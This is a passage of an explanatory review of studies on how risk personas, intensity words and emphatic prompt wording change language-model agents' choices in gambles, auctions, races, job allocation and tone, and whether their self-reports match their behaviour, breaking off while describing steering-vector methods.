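The two "Instruct" models moved further towards risk than the base models they came from. A base model has only learned to continue text, so a persona is just more text before the question, and many continuations are plausible. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests paired with good replies, so it learns to do what the prompt asks.

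Some of the gap may be noise. Picking letters at random would give an average of about 30 points if the points within each item are evenly spaced. The base Llama model's "aggressive" score of 31.16 is close to that, so we can't tell from the average alone whether it was playing a mildly bold investor or often answering at random. Wang and colleagues also used a chat format for the instruction-tuned models but not for the base models, so tuning is not the only difference between them.

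The mathematics model and the DeepSeek model, which developers trained for reasoning, moved by less than a third of the available room. The experiment capped each reply at 50 tokens (pieces of words) and asked for only a letter, so these models had almost no space to reason. The result therefore does not show that reasoning protects a model from a persona.

### What the prompts asked for

The word "aggressive" appears in only one of the five aggressive prompts, and "cautious" in only one of the five cautious ones. The others describe characters. The aggressive ones include a trader from WallStreetBets, an online forum known for speculative bets, who is "completely unfazed by volatility or total loss", and a startup founder whose career depends on high-stakes risks. The cautious ones include a retiree on a fixed income and a parent saving for a child's college fund.

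Several of the cautious prompts change the character's circumstances as well as their attitude. A retiree who can't replace lost savings has good reason to turn down an investment they would have accepted at thirty. In another prompt, the model advises a conservative client, which changes who bears the risk, and we have seen that some models become more cautious when they choose for someone else. The table therefore shows the effect of the whole character on the score. To measure the effect of the adjective alone, an experimenter would have to keep the young trader in the prompt and delete only the word "aggressive".

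The $10 bet that Ouyang and colleagues gave to a small Mistral model comes closer to testing such labels alone, because the instructions only named an attitude to risk. From its stake without an instruction, the model moved 58% of the way to the maximum when told to be risk-loving and 68% of the way to the minimum when told to be risk-averse. A short label can therefore change a bet without a biography, at least in one weak model from 2023.

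The high questionnaire scores are not necessarily a problem. If a prompt tells a model to play a trader who doesn't care about total loss, and then asks how that trader would invest, the risky answers are the right ones, and a score of 25 would mean the model had failed to follow the instruction. Wang and colleagues' result is good evidence that the models complied, but it can't show that they overreacted, because nobody specified what score the prompts should produce.

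The objection is weaker for an operator who writes only "be aggressive". The "aggressive" portfolio in the Charles Schwab table still holds a fifth of its money in bonds and cash, and someone content with that mix might score well below 44.60. But "be aggressive" is also much milder than the prompts in this experiment and might produce a lower score.

### Personality adjectives and the price of a gamble

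In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) measured risk attitude with gambles instead of a questionnaire, and their prompts used adjectives about personality instead of risk. They based the prompts on the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each prompt set one trait with a list of adjectives and its strength with words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". A prompt for low conscientiousness, for example, has the model describe itself as "very unsure, very messy, very irresponsible" and so on.

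They tested seven models from 2024. Each model read 56 gambles and named the smallest sure amount it would accept instead of each one, or the largest sure loss if the gamble was bad on average. This asks for the certainty equivalent directly. Hartley and colleagues repeated the procedure 15 times and fitted the answers to the value function of prospect theory:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

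Without a persona, GPT-4o and both Gemini models valued gambles at almost exactly their expected value. An α below 1 means risk aversion over gains, a β below 1 means risk seeking over losses, and a λ above 1 means loss aversion. GPT-4o had an α of 0.99, a β of 1.00 and a λ of 0.97, and both Gemini models had 1.00 for all three.

People who score high on openness tend to take more risk with gains and less with losses, so α and β would both rise with openness in a model that copied the human pattern. The table gives the rank correlation between the prompt's openness level and each fitted value. A correlation of 1 means the value always rose with the level, and an asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

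| Model | α (gains) | β (losses) | λ (loss aversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52* | 0.44* | −0.30* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41* | 0.46* | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34* | 0.47* |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51* | −0.32* | −0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33* | −0.19 | −0.21 |

Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet followed the human pattern. The two Gemini models became more risk-averse over gains as openness rose. Hartley and colleagues suggest that smaller models lose human-like biases when developers train them to imitate larger ones. This fits the GPT-4o pair but not the Gemini pair, where the smaller model responded more strongly than the larger one, in the opposite direction from humans.

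A persona can clearly change how a model describes itself without reliably changing how it prices gambles. The openness prompts moved GPT-4o mini's average score on a separate personality questionnaire from 1.0 to 4.5 out of 5, yet its pricing of gambles showed no reliable trend. GPT-4 Turbo followed the human pattern within the low levels of openness and within the high levels, but not between the two groups, where the prompt replaces its adjectives with their opposites. It seems to have handled "very" and "extremely" consistently, but not the change from "unimaginative" to "imaginative".

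Most of GPT-4o's correlation of 0.52 must come from low-openness personas making it more cautious. The model was almost exactly risk-neutral by default, and no level of openness made it risk-seeking over gains, so the high-openness personas can't have made it noticeably bolder. Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, was risk-averse at low levels of openness and risk-seeking at high ones.

The earlier preprint of *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports a slope, which, unlike a correlation, measures the size of the change. Although the prompt didn't mention risk, GPT-4o's α rose by 0.039 per level, or about 0.3 from the lowest level to the highest. If α went from 0.65 to 0.96, for example, the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of winning $100 would rise substantially, from about $34 to $49, ignoring any distortion of the probabilities.

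It is hard to say which adjectives caused the openness effect. The low-openness list includes "unintelligent" and "unanalytical", and a model playing an unintelligent person may misjudge the value of gambles. The high-extraversion list includes "bold" and "adventurous and daring", the closest terms in the experiment to "aggressive", but extraversion had no significant effect on any of GPT-4o's three values. Besides openness, only agreeableness had a significant effect, and it went with lower loss aversion.

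The preprint's results differ here too. It reports a small but significant correlation between extraversion and α, and significant correlations between each of the five traits and loss aversion. It used an earlier release of GPT-4o, fewer runs and a different measure of correlation, so the disagreement could come from the model or the analysis. A list of traits may not have the same effect on risk after a model update.

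Other work suggests that the effect of a persona depends on the task. *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?* (2024) gave Big Five personas a simulated investment task. Their risk appetite, impulsivity and learning style mostly differed as research on people would predict, but their environmental attitudes did not. The personas' behavior was also more humanlike in the simulation than in a survey. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, 2025) found that models made reasonable choices for an assigned persona in simple risk problems but did worse in more complex economic ones.

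### Risk personas on 2026 models

The available evidence suggests that newer models still respond to personas, even though they calculate more and respond less to incidental wording. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave risk personas to several current models in a game about an AI development race. In every round, each company chooses "Safe", which advances it by 1 step, or "Unsafe", which advances it by 1.5 steps and also brings a higher immediate payoff. The company in front when the race ends wins a prize of 100, but may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each race. The players don't know how long the race will last.

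The personas had six levels, adapted from a scale that economists use to sort people by the riskiest gamble they will accept. The table shows how much the share of Unsafe choices rose from the lowest level to the highest.

| Model | Rise in Unsafe choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
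| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

The largest possible rise is 100 points, so for two of the models the persona determined almost every choice. GPT-5.6 Terra is a sibling of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose choices on the token gamble barely moved under dozens of rewordings. The two results are compatible because a risk persona, unlike an incidental rewording, gives a model a new rule to choose by.

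Without a persona, Claude Opus 5 responded sensibly to the odds, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum setback risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. A swing of 81.6 points across races with different odds would be very hard to produce if the model had kept responding this way, so the persona probably overrode this behavior in many races.

Among 341 human players, by contrast, the riskiness of the gamble they chose beforehand had almost no correlation with their Unsafe choices in the race (r = −0.015). Pham and colleagues conclude that a risk persona works as a strong instruction about how to play rather than the equivalent of a person's disposition. That seems right, and it is another reason not to expect a persona to behave like a mild human trait.

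Pham and colleagues call their experiment exploratory. Their text does not give the wording of the personas, so we can't tell how closely the top level resembles "be aggressive". They checked in detail whether a model understood the game, but only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much weaker model, which recalled 97% of the rules but answered only 17% of the expected-payoff questions correctly. The current models probably understand the game better, but some of their choices could still reflect the label more than the stakes. Like the older experiments, this one uses personas. Operators would most like to see a test that adds a single adjective to an otherwise identical prompt on a 2026 frontier model, but none of these studies does that.

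### Why bold and cautious instructions have unequal effects

In some experiments, a bold instruction changes behaviour a lot and a cautious one hardly at all. The clearest case is in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, where Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sell an item by auction 60 times. Before each auction, the model set a reserve price (the lowest price it would accept) from 0 to 100. The highest bidder then paid the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever was greater. If nobody was willing to pay the reserve price, the model earned nothing, so a high reserve price was a gamble on finding a keen buyer.

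The models set higher reserve prices when told they were risk-seeking, but when told they were risk-averse, they set prices close to those they had set with no instruction. Feng and colleagues infer that the models were already cautious by default.

Comparing the models' prices with the most profitable price supports this. In the version of the auction whose instructions the paper prints, most buyers will pay very little, and the most a buyer will pay averages 25 (the chance that this limit is below v is the cube root of v/100). With one buyer, a reserve price of r earns r × (1 − (r/100)^(1/3)) on average, which is highest when r is about 42. The item then sells only a quarter of the time, for an average profit of 10.5. GPT-4o set an average price of about 2 when there was one buyer. A price of 2 sells the item 73% of the time but earns only about 1.5 on average. In theory, the best price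 is about 42 for any number of buyers, but the models' overall average prices were 16 for GPT-4o, 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Prices this low could come from caution or from a failure to work out the best price. Either way, a "risk-averse" instruction describes what the model is already doing, while a "risk-seeking" one could move its price closer to the one that makes the most money.

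In Feng and colleagues' second task, the models had a different default. They played a newspaper seller who orders stock before knowing the day's demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. If a paper costs $4 and sells for $10, the best order is 180, because the chance of selling one more paper is then 40%, just enough to cover its cost. The models ordered close to the best quantity by default, so their orders could move either way. Here the risk-averse instruction did lower orders, and the risk-seeking one raised them.

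The prompts in both tasks name an action as well as an attitude. The risk-averse newspaper seller's prompt, for example, includes "you prefer to under-order", so the experiment can't show that "risk-averse" alone would have lowered orders. But the auction prompts were similarly direct, and the cautious one still had little effect, which suggests that the default is the main cause of the difference.

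Pham and colleagues' races with three to five companies show the same thing from both ends. Averaged over leaders and followers, the two models in this part of the study chose Unsafe at these rates:

| Model | Two lowest personas | No persona | Two middle personas | Two highest personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 7% | 25% | 38% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3% | 84% | 95% | 99% |

In percentage points, bold personas had the larger effect on GPT-5-nano, and cautious personas had by far the larger effect on GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano was careful by default and GPT-5.4-nano was reckless, so each had more room to move in the opposite direction. Even the middle personas made both models bolder than they were with no persona, so a "moderate" label cannot be relied on to leave a model's behaviour unchanged.

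In Wang and colleagues' questionnaire scores, five of the six models moved further in raw points under the aggressive prompts than under the cautious ones. But as a share of the room available, three moved further towards caution, two moved further towards risk, and one moved equally in both directions. Aggressive wording therefore did not consistently have a stronger effect than cautious wording.

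The room a model has to move doesn't fully explain how far it moves. GPT-5-nano used 70% of the room below its default but only 44% of the room above it, and GPT-4o stayed at or below risk-neutral under every openness persona, although the task allowed it to name higher prices. Still, a model's default is the first thing to check when an instruction seems to do nothing. If "be cautious" has no visible effect on a trading agent, the agent may have ignored the instruction or may already have been cautious. Only a run without the instruction can show which.

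## Whether the size of the change matches the instruction

The second premise of the worry about telling an agent to "be aggressive" is that the instruction changes its behaviour more than the operator intended. Personas clearly produce large shifts in some tasks, but that is only a problem if the operator wanted smaller ones. Researchers who have compared the shift with some standard have found no general tendency to overshoot. Some instructions change behaviour too much, some change it too little, and a few push it in the wrong direction.

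An instruction's gain is the change it produces divided by the change its author intended. A gain above 1 is an overshoot, a gain below 1 is an undershoot, and a negative gain means that the agent moved the wrong way. When the author intended no change, the gain is undefined, but any change is too much.

The intended size of the change can come from three sources. Some tasks have a known right answer, which determines how far an instruction should move the agent. In other cases, the operator has a number in mind and can compare the result with it. When the instruction is only an adjective, the natural standard is how people read the word. If most traders take "aggressive" to mean 80% in stocks, an agent that puts in 95% has overshot by their standard. This standard would be the most useful for tone instructions, but it is the hardest to find data on.

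### An auction in which risk attitude should not matter

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $30 to one bidder, regardless of what the others think it is worth. The table shows this bidder's profit from three bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Bid $25 | Bid $30 | Bid $35 |
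|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $27 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| $33 | $0 | $0 | −$3 |

Bidding $30 is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. The comparison uses no probabilities, so it holds whether a bidder hates or enjoys uncertainty, as long as they prefer more money to less. The rival's bid sets the price, so bidding lower doesn't reduce it and only gives up some profitable wins. A risk persona should therefore leave bids unchanged.

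In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran this auction with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each auction had three bidders, with values drawn at random from $0 to $49. The risk instructions gave the example of a coin toss worth $0 or $10, for which a risk-averse bidder would pay $4, a risk-neutral one $5 and a risk-seeking one $6.

Without a persona, the models bid $2.67 too low on average. With the risk-averse text, they bid $4.71 too low. Zhu and colleagues also measured the average absolute error, in which overbids and underbids can't cancel out. The risk-averse text raised it from $3.20 to $4.71, the largest increase among the 20 prompt changes they tested, and the error grew in all four models. With so few models, the increase was not significant in their strictest statistical check.

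The risk-seeking text had its largest effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which went from bidding 49 cents too low on average to bidding $8.40 too high. But the average absolute error across the four models rose only from $3.20 to $3.49. If each model made the same number of bids, the average error of the other three must have fallen from about $3.60 to less than $1.90. Those three had been bidding too low, and the push upwards partly cancelled that error, so an operator who checked only their accuracy would wrongly conclude that the persona had helped.

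The cost of these errors grows faster than their size. A bidder with a value of $30, facing two rivals who bid their true values, can expect a profit of about $3.75 per auction. Always bidding $2.67 too low would reduce that profit by about 8 cents, and always bidding $4.71 too low would reduce it by about 25 cents. Always bidding $8.40 too high would reduce it by about $1.05, more than a quarter.

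The models' written plans suggest why they bid too low. The most common plan was to "bid just below my value to keep a profit margin", which makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. But even there, the risk-averse persona lowered bids when it should have raised them. A risk-averse bidder should bid closer to their value, accepting a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. The models seem to have taken "risk-averse" as a cue to spend less, without working out how risk aversion should affect the bid.

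Lower bids are harder to defend as compliance here because the prompt stated a precise preference about a coin toss, and that preference does not affect the best bid. An operator who tells a bidding agent to be cautious, by contrast, might want it to spend less.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same personas in deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools. Each student submits a ranking of schools and applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. Being rejected never lowers a student's chances at the next school on their list, so a student can't gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever their attitude to risk.

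Each ranking of four schools contained six pairs. Without a persona, the models put 4.2% of pairs in the wrong order, or about one pair in every four rankings. With the risk-averse persona, they put about 18.8% in the wrong order, or slightly more than one pair per ranking. The prompt stated which schools most applicants favoured, so models given cautious personas may have ranked popular schools lower to avoid rejection. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking texts also raised the error rate, but by less. Since a neutral attitude gives no reason to misreport, some of the added errors probably came from mentioning risk at all.

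All four models are old. The newer GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within 3 cents of the item's value to them on average. Zhu and colleagues report no persona results for these models, so we don't know whether a risk persona would change their bids. Another change of wording did raise Claude Sonnet 5's average error, from zero to $8.70. When the prompt described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid, the model often worked out the best bid for a first-price auction instead. The same wording had no effect on GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

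### From an intensity word to a number

Operators often qualify instructions with intensity words such as "slightly" or "significantly". Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested ten of these words on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6,620 runs. The model managed a simulated job divided among three tasks and could change each task's share of the time with a tool call. In the simplest version, the request was for architects to spend, for example, "slightly more time on innovation", and did not mention the current share. The table shows the median share the model chose at its least random setting.

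| Intensity word | Share given to innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly" and "somewhat", for example, gave the same result. The order mostly followed Tabach's ranking of the words by strength, with a rank correlation of 0.845, but "moderately" produced a smaller share than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have read "moderately" as a call for restraint, as in "keep things moderate", rather than as the size of the increase.

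Half of the time also seems like a lot for "slightly more", since an even split among three tasks would give innovation a third. But Tabach did not test a request with no intensity word, so the model may choose 50% for any request for an increase. When control prompts asked for exact percentages, the model set them exactly, so the problem lay in how it interpreted the words rather than how it used the tool.

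Tabach next stated the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%, and asked for an increase. On a scale where 1 means that a factor explains all the variation in the final share, the starting share scored 0.782 and the word scored only 0.079. Some of this difference is built into the measure, because an increase from 75% has to end between 75% and 100%, whatever the word.

A fairer test is to compare strong and weak words from the same starting point. From 0% or 5%, the strong words led to final shares about 40 points higher than the weak ones. From 50%, the gap was only 5 points, and from 75%, all ten words led to 80%. If the gap had shrunk in proportion to the room left below 100%, it would have been about 20 points from 50% and 10 points from 75%. The gap therefore shrank much faster than the remaining room did.

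When the share started at 89%, a stronger word could produce a smaller change. With the five weakest words, the model made a small increase every time. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it changed nothing in any of the 90 runs, and with "dramatically" it changed nothing in 29 of 30. It usually replied that the shares had to add up to 100%. But with "drastically", it changed the share in 28 of 30 runs, typically to about 91%. According to Tabach, the model took "drastically" to mean "as much as possible", which it could still do, while the other strong words implied an increase too large to fit within 100%.

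Dividing up working time involves no gamble, so these results do not measure risk appetite. But instructions to trading agents often have the same form. Told to "substantially increase our exposure," an agent that responded as Haiku did would buy a lot if the account was 5% invested and nothing if it was 89% invested. Tabach tested one small model on one task, and only with instructions to increase an amount.

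We also can't calculate a gain from these results, because Tabach has not yet asked people what shares they would choose. People may also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same. In earlier research that Tabach cites, adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" could multiply an adjective's rated strength by a fairly stable amount. In work on vague words for probability, the average numbers people gave for the words fell in order, but individual answers varied widely. If people show the same compression as the model, then the model interprets the words as well as anyone could, and the operator needs to state a number.

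### A persona that asked for the highest average payoff

Some personas state what the agent should do clearly enough that we can check its behaviour against their plain meaning. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested eight risk personas this way on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The agent looked for food at one of nine locations, each closer to a predator than the last. Location x was worth x² points, so the rewards ran from 1 to 81. If the predator attacked, the agent lost 10 points instead of earning the reward. Attacks were more likely at higher-numbered locations, but the agent had to learn the probabilities over 120 rounds.

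Okada and colleagues fitted a formula for the value that an agent places on each location:

value = p × (x²)^θ − (1 − p) × 10^θ

Here p is the agent's estimated chance of avoiding an attack, and θ (theta) measures its attitude to risk. At θ = 1, the value is the expected payoff, so the agent is risk-neutral. When θ is below 1, large rewards count for less relative to the loss, and the agent is risk-averse. At θ = 0, the size of the reward has no effect and only safety matters.

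Suppose an agent estimates a 70% chance that location 4 is safe and a 30% chance that location 8 is. The expected payoffs are 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 10 = 8.2 points at location 4 and 0.3 × 64 − 0.7 × 10 = 12.2 points at location 8, so an agent with θ = 1 prefers location 8. At θ = 0.33, the values are about 1.1 and −0.3, so the agent prefers location 4.

Fifty agents played the game with each persona, 400 in total. The table paraphrases the personas and gives the average θ for each.

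| Persona | Average θ | Label in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; take the safe option | 0.00 | |
| Risk is generally unwise; lean towards the safer option | 0.00 | |
| The highest average payoff is best; weigh gain and loss evenly | 0.33 | averse |
| Take the bolder option only when it pays off on balance | 0.57 | |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | neutral |
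| Risk is generally worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 | risky |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.43 | |
| Risks are worthwhile for larger rewards; go for the bold option | 1.46 | |

For comparison, the average was 0.65 for agents without a persona and 0.739 for 764 people.

The persona labelled "averse" begins, "You believe the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff", which is almost a definition of risk neutrality, and it contains no request for caution. Okada and colleagues chose their three personas for the clear gaps between their fitted values, and this one had made the agents cautious. An operator who wrote the same text would presumably want a θ of 1, which is 0.35 above the default. The measured value was 0.32 below the default, so the gain was about −0.9.

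The fitted θ can be misleading. For example, the formula assumes a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices, so θ could be distorted for an agent that chose more randomly. The points that the agents earned are a simpler check that doesn't depend on the formula. In the second half of the solo rounds of the main experiment, agents with the "averse" persona earned 7.70 points per round, compared with 11.62 for agents without a persona, 12.09 for "neutral" and 14.68 for "risky". The "averse" agents therefore earned the least, although they were supposed to seek the highest average payoff. The "risky" agents came closest to that goal because an attack reduced the score by only 10 points, so bold play earned more in this game.

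The reply format may explain part of this failure. Agents had to answer with a single line containing the location, with no space to estimate average payoffs. We have seen that models choose closer to expected value when they can calculate it, so the same persona might produce the behavior it describes in a model that reasons before answering.

The other personas show the same uneven steps as the intensity words. Agents told only to "lean toward the safer option" chose location 1 in every round, as did those with the stronger cautious persona, so they could never earn more than a point per round. The "moderate risks" persona produced about the same boldness as the most risk-loving one, but the fit did not allow values above 1.5, which could have hidden a difference between the boldest personas. The rank correlation between θ and the intended order of the five main personas was still 0.94.

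In a smaller pilot with ten agents per level, plain labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" covered the same range, with average θ running from 0.00 to 1.35. Big Five personality descriptions covered a narrower range, from 0.07 to 0.92. An operator can therefore move this model's risk appetite to an extreme without an elaborate persona, but will find it difficult to set an intermediate level.

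### Undershoot in emotional tone

"Be aggressive" can also affect how an agent writes, and the evidence suggests that tone changes less than requested. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026), Kim and Khalid trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write with a requested emotional tone. They described tone by its valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is), each on a scale from −1 to 1. During training, the model produced several replies to each request, and a separate model estimated their tone. The training then taught Llama to prefer replies closer to the target.

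Kim and Khalid varied the requested value from −1 to 1 and plotted the measured value against it. They defined gain as the slope of the best-fitting straight line, averaged over prompts. A slope of 1 would mean that the tone changed by as much as requested. The gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. Requests for the most positive tone possible produced text that scored only about 0.19.

Yet the correlation between requested and measured valence was 0.94. As with the rank correlations for personality adjectives, a high correlation does not show that the change was the right size. A model that always delivered a quarter of the requested change would have a correlation of 1 and a gain of 0.25.

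Kim and Khalid attribute the undershoot to the replies the model produced during training, which rarely expressed extreme emotion even when the target was extreme. Training therefore had few extreme replies to reward. They then spread the targets evenly across the range and sampled more replies, with more randomness. This raised the gain for valence to 0.40, and to 0.44 in a second model, Qwen3-8B. Arousal barely improved in the Llama model.

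Some of the undershoot may come from how tone was measured. The scoring model learned from mostly neutral texts, and imperfect scoring models tend to give estimates that are too close to the average. A second scoring model gave the same result but could share the bias. No people judged the replies, so a text that scored 0.38 might strike a person as very cheerful.

The explanation also suggests that an agent can undershoot in tone without undershooting in its risky choices. A very excited paragraph differs from the model's usual writing in almost every word, but a reckless bet may differ from a careful one by a single digit. The same instruction could therefore have a gain well below 1 for an agent's emails and well above 1 for its trades.

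One way to control the strength of a trait is to show the model a whole scale of adjectives. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) did this for 16 personality traits in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a method called Specific Attribute Control (*SAC*). Their prompts listed adjectives for five levels of a trait and specified the target level. For warmth, level 1 was "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", and level 5 was "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The models then answered questions, such as how often they cheer people up, on a scale from 1 to 5.

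Chittem and colleagues tested levels 1, 3 and 5. Scores for the chosen trait fell well below the model's default at level 1, stayed near it at level 3 and rose above it at level 5. An older method, which describes a person with a lot of the trait, did much worse. In 11 of 16 cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered the trait it was supposed to raise.

The idea is sensible, because a word like "aggressive" is easier to interpret next to weaker and stronger alternatives. But a model could get a perfect score on the test by repeating a number, because the prompt gave it a level from 1 to 5 and then asked for an answer from 1 to 5. The experiment also didn't measure any choices, so we don't know whether a similar scale for risk would produce evenly spaced bets.

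### Emphatic wording and newer models

Developers' advice suggests that the effect of strong wording can change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did. Operators sometimes used phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because older models used a tool too rarely. The same phrase may make these newer models use the tool too often. Anthropic recommends softening such "aggressive language" to "Use this tool when...".

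"Aggressive" in this advice describes how emphatic the prompt is, not the agent's character. The advice is about tool use, and Anthropic tells readers to test advice that names a model before applying it to a different one. But tool calls are actions, so the advice is some evidence that an emphatic instruction can push an agent's actions further than intended.

*OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, from The Decoder, reports that OpenAI recommends reserving words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as security rules, and using decision rules for matters of judgement. How much risk to take is usually a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* guide describes the model as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly, which could be dangerous with a colourful persona. If an operator describes a trader who is unfazed by total loss, a literal reading gives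 the agent no reason to avoid losing everything.

Old prompts can cause problems even without emphatic words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against copying over every instruction from an older prompt, because detailed instructions that helped earlier models can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes a similar problem that Anthropic found in its coding agent, Claude Code, where single requests contained conflicting instructions such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". A trading prompt that tells the model both to be aggressive and to protect capital has the same flaw, and its effect on risk depends on how the model resolves the conflict.

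An operator who has strengthened a risk instruction to suit one model should therefore measure its effect again after switching to another. Suppose the old model made half of each change requested, so the operator asked for twice the change they wanted. A new model that makes the full change requested would then change its behavior twice as much as the operator wanted.

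## Whether a persona changes what a model does or only what it says

The quickest way to check a risk instruction is to ask the agent about itself, for example to see whether an agent with a "cautious" system prompt describes itself as cautious. This check is reliable only if the prompt changes the agent's choices as well as its answers, which is the third premise of the worry about "be aggressive". We have seen that prompts about risk can move questionnaire scores by most of the available range. Their effect on choices seems to depend largely on how directly they address the choice.

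### Personas that change the answers

People with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, personas with a lot of self-control. The models filled in personality questionnaires and played the Columbia Card Task, in which they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over.

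Han and colleagues then tested how well each result predicted whether a run had used the persona. Each one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported self-control multiplied the odds that the run had used the persona by roughly 9 to 18, depending on how they wrote the persona. The same increase in card-task risk-taking multiplied the odds by only 0.9 to 1.2, which was not statistically different from no effect.

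This test pools all twelve models, so it could miss the effect of a persona that made some of them bolder and others more cautious. Self-control is also not an instruction about risk. On the earlier example board, the most profitable choice is 11 cards, so a disciplined player would aim for that instead of the fewest cards.

Broad personality questions may also be the wrong ones to ask. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models about their intentions for the task itself, such as whether they would flip cards carefully. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while broad traits rarely exceed 0.20. Across repeated runs of the same model, the average correlation between stated intentions and card choices was 0.22 when the questions and the game were in one conversation, and 0.12 when they were in separate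 ones. Broad personality scores predicted almost none of the variation in card choices in either case.

Asking models what they intend to do can also change what they do. In another task from this study, models answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree. The correlation between their stated intentions and how far they gave in was 0.47 when the questions about intentions came earlier in the same conversation, and −0.07 when they did not. The models stated fairly similar intentions in both settings but behaved differently, so the questions had probably influenced their behaviour.

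Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a reliable link between answers and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving the models 30 personas made their answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but didn't create such a link in any of the other nine. The personas described people with different jobs and backgrounds, so we can't infer from this result whether a risk persona would change a model's choices.

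### Applying the same change to answers and choices

A persona might affect a model's questionnaire answers and its play in a card game differently just because the surrounding text differs. Kocielnik and colleagues, whose October 2026 study is the source of the directive "Flip as many cards as possible", avoided this problem by leaving the prompt alone and using a steering vector to make the same change inside the model during both tests.

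Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To build a steering vector for risk, researchers record the activations while the model reads bold texts and again while it reads cautious ones. They average each set and subtract the cautious average from the bold one. In a toy model with two numbers per token, averages of (3, 1) for bold texts and (1, 1) for cautious ones would give a difference of (2, 0), so the vector would point along the first number. The researchers scale the vector to length 1 and add it to the activations while the model does something else:

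new activations = old activations + α × σ × v

Here v is the vector, σ is the standard deviation of the model's activations along it, and α is the dose. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly used a dose of 1, applied at several middle layers. They measured a vector's effect as the difference between the score with the vector added and the score with it subtracted.

They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. The models played the card task and the balloon task, and answered two questionnaires. One was DOSPERT, which asks about risky activities. The other was a 44-item Big Five questionnaire that never mentions risk, which the researchers scored by how well the answers matched the typical personality of people who take risks. They built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families:

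- Task instructions (two methods) use commands such as "Take maximum risks", or statements such as "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy" in the card task.
- Own choices (two methods) use no text about attitudes. The researchers compared activations on boards where the model tended to turn over many cards with activations on boards where it tended to turn over few.
- Risk descriptions (three methods) describe a person who takes risks, such as someone who "happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards".
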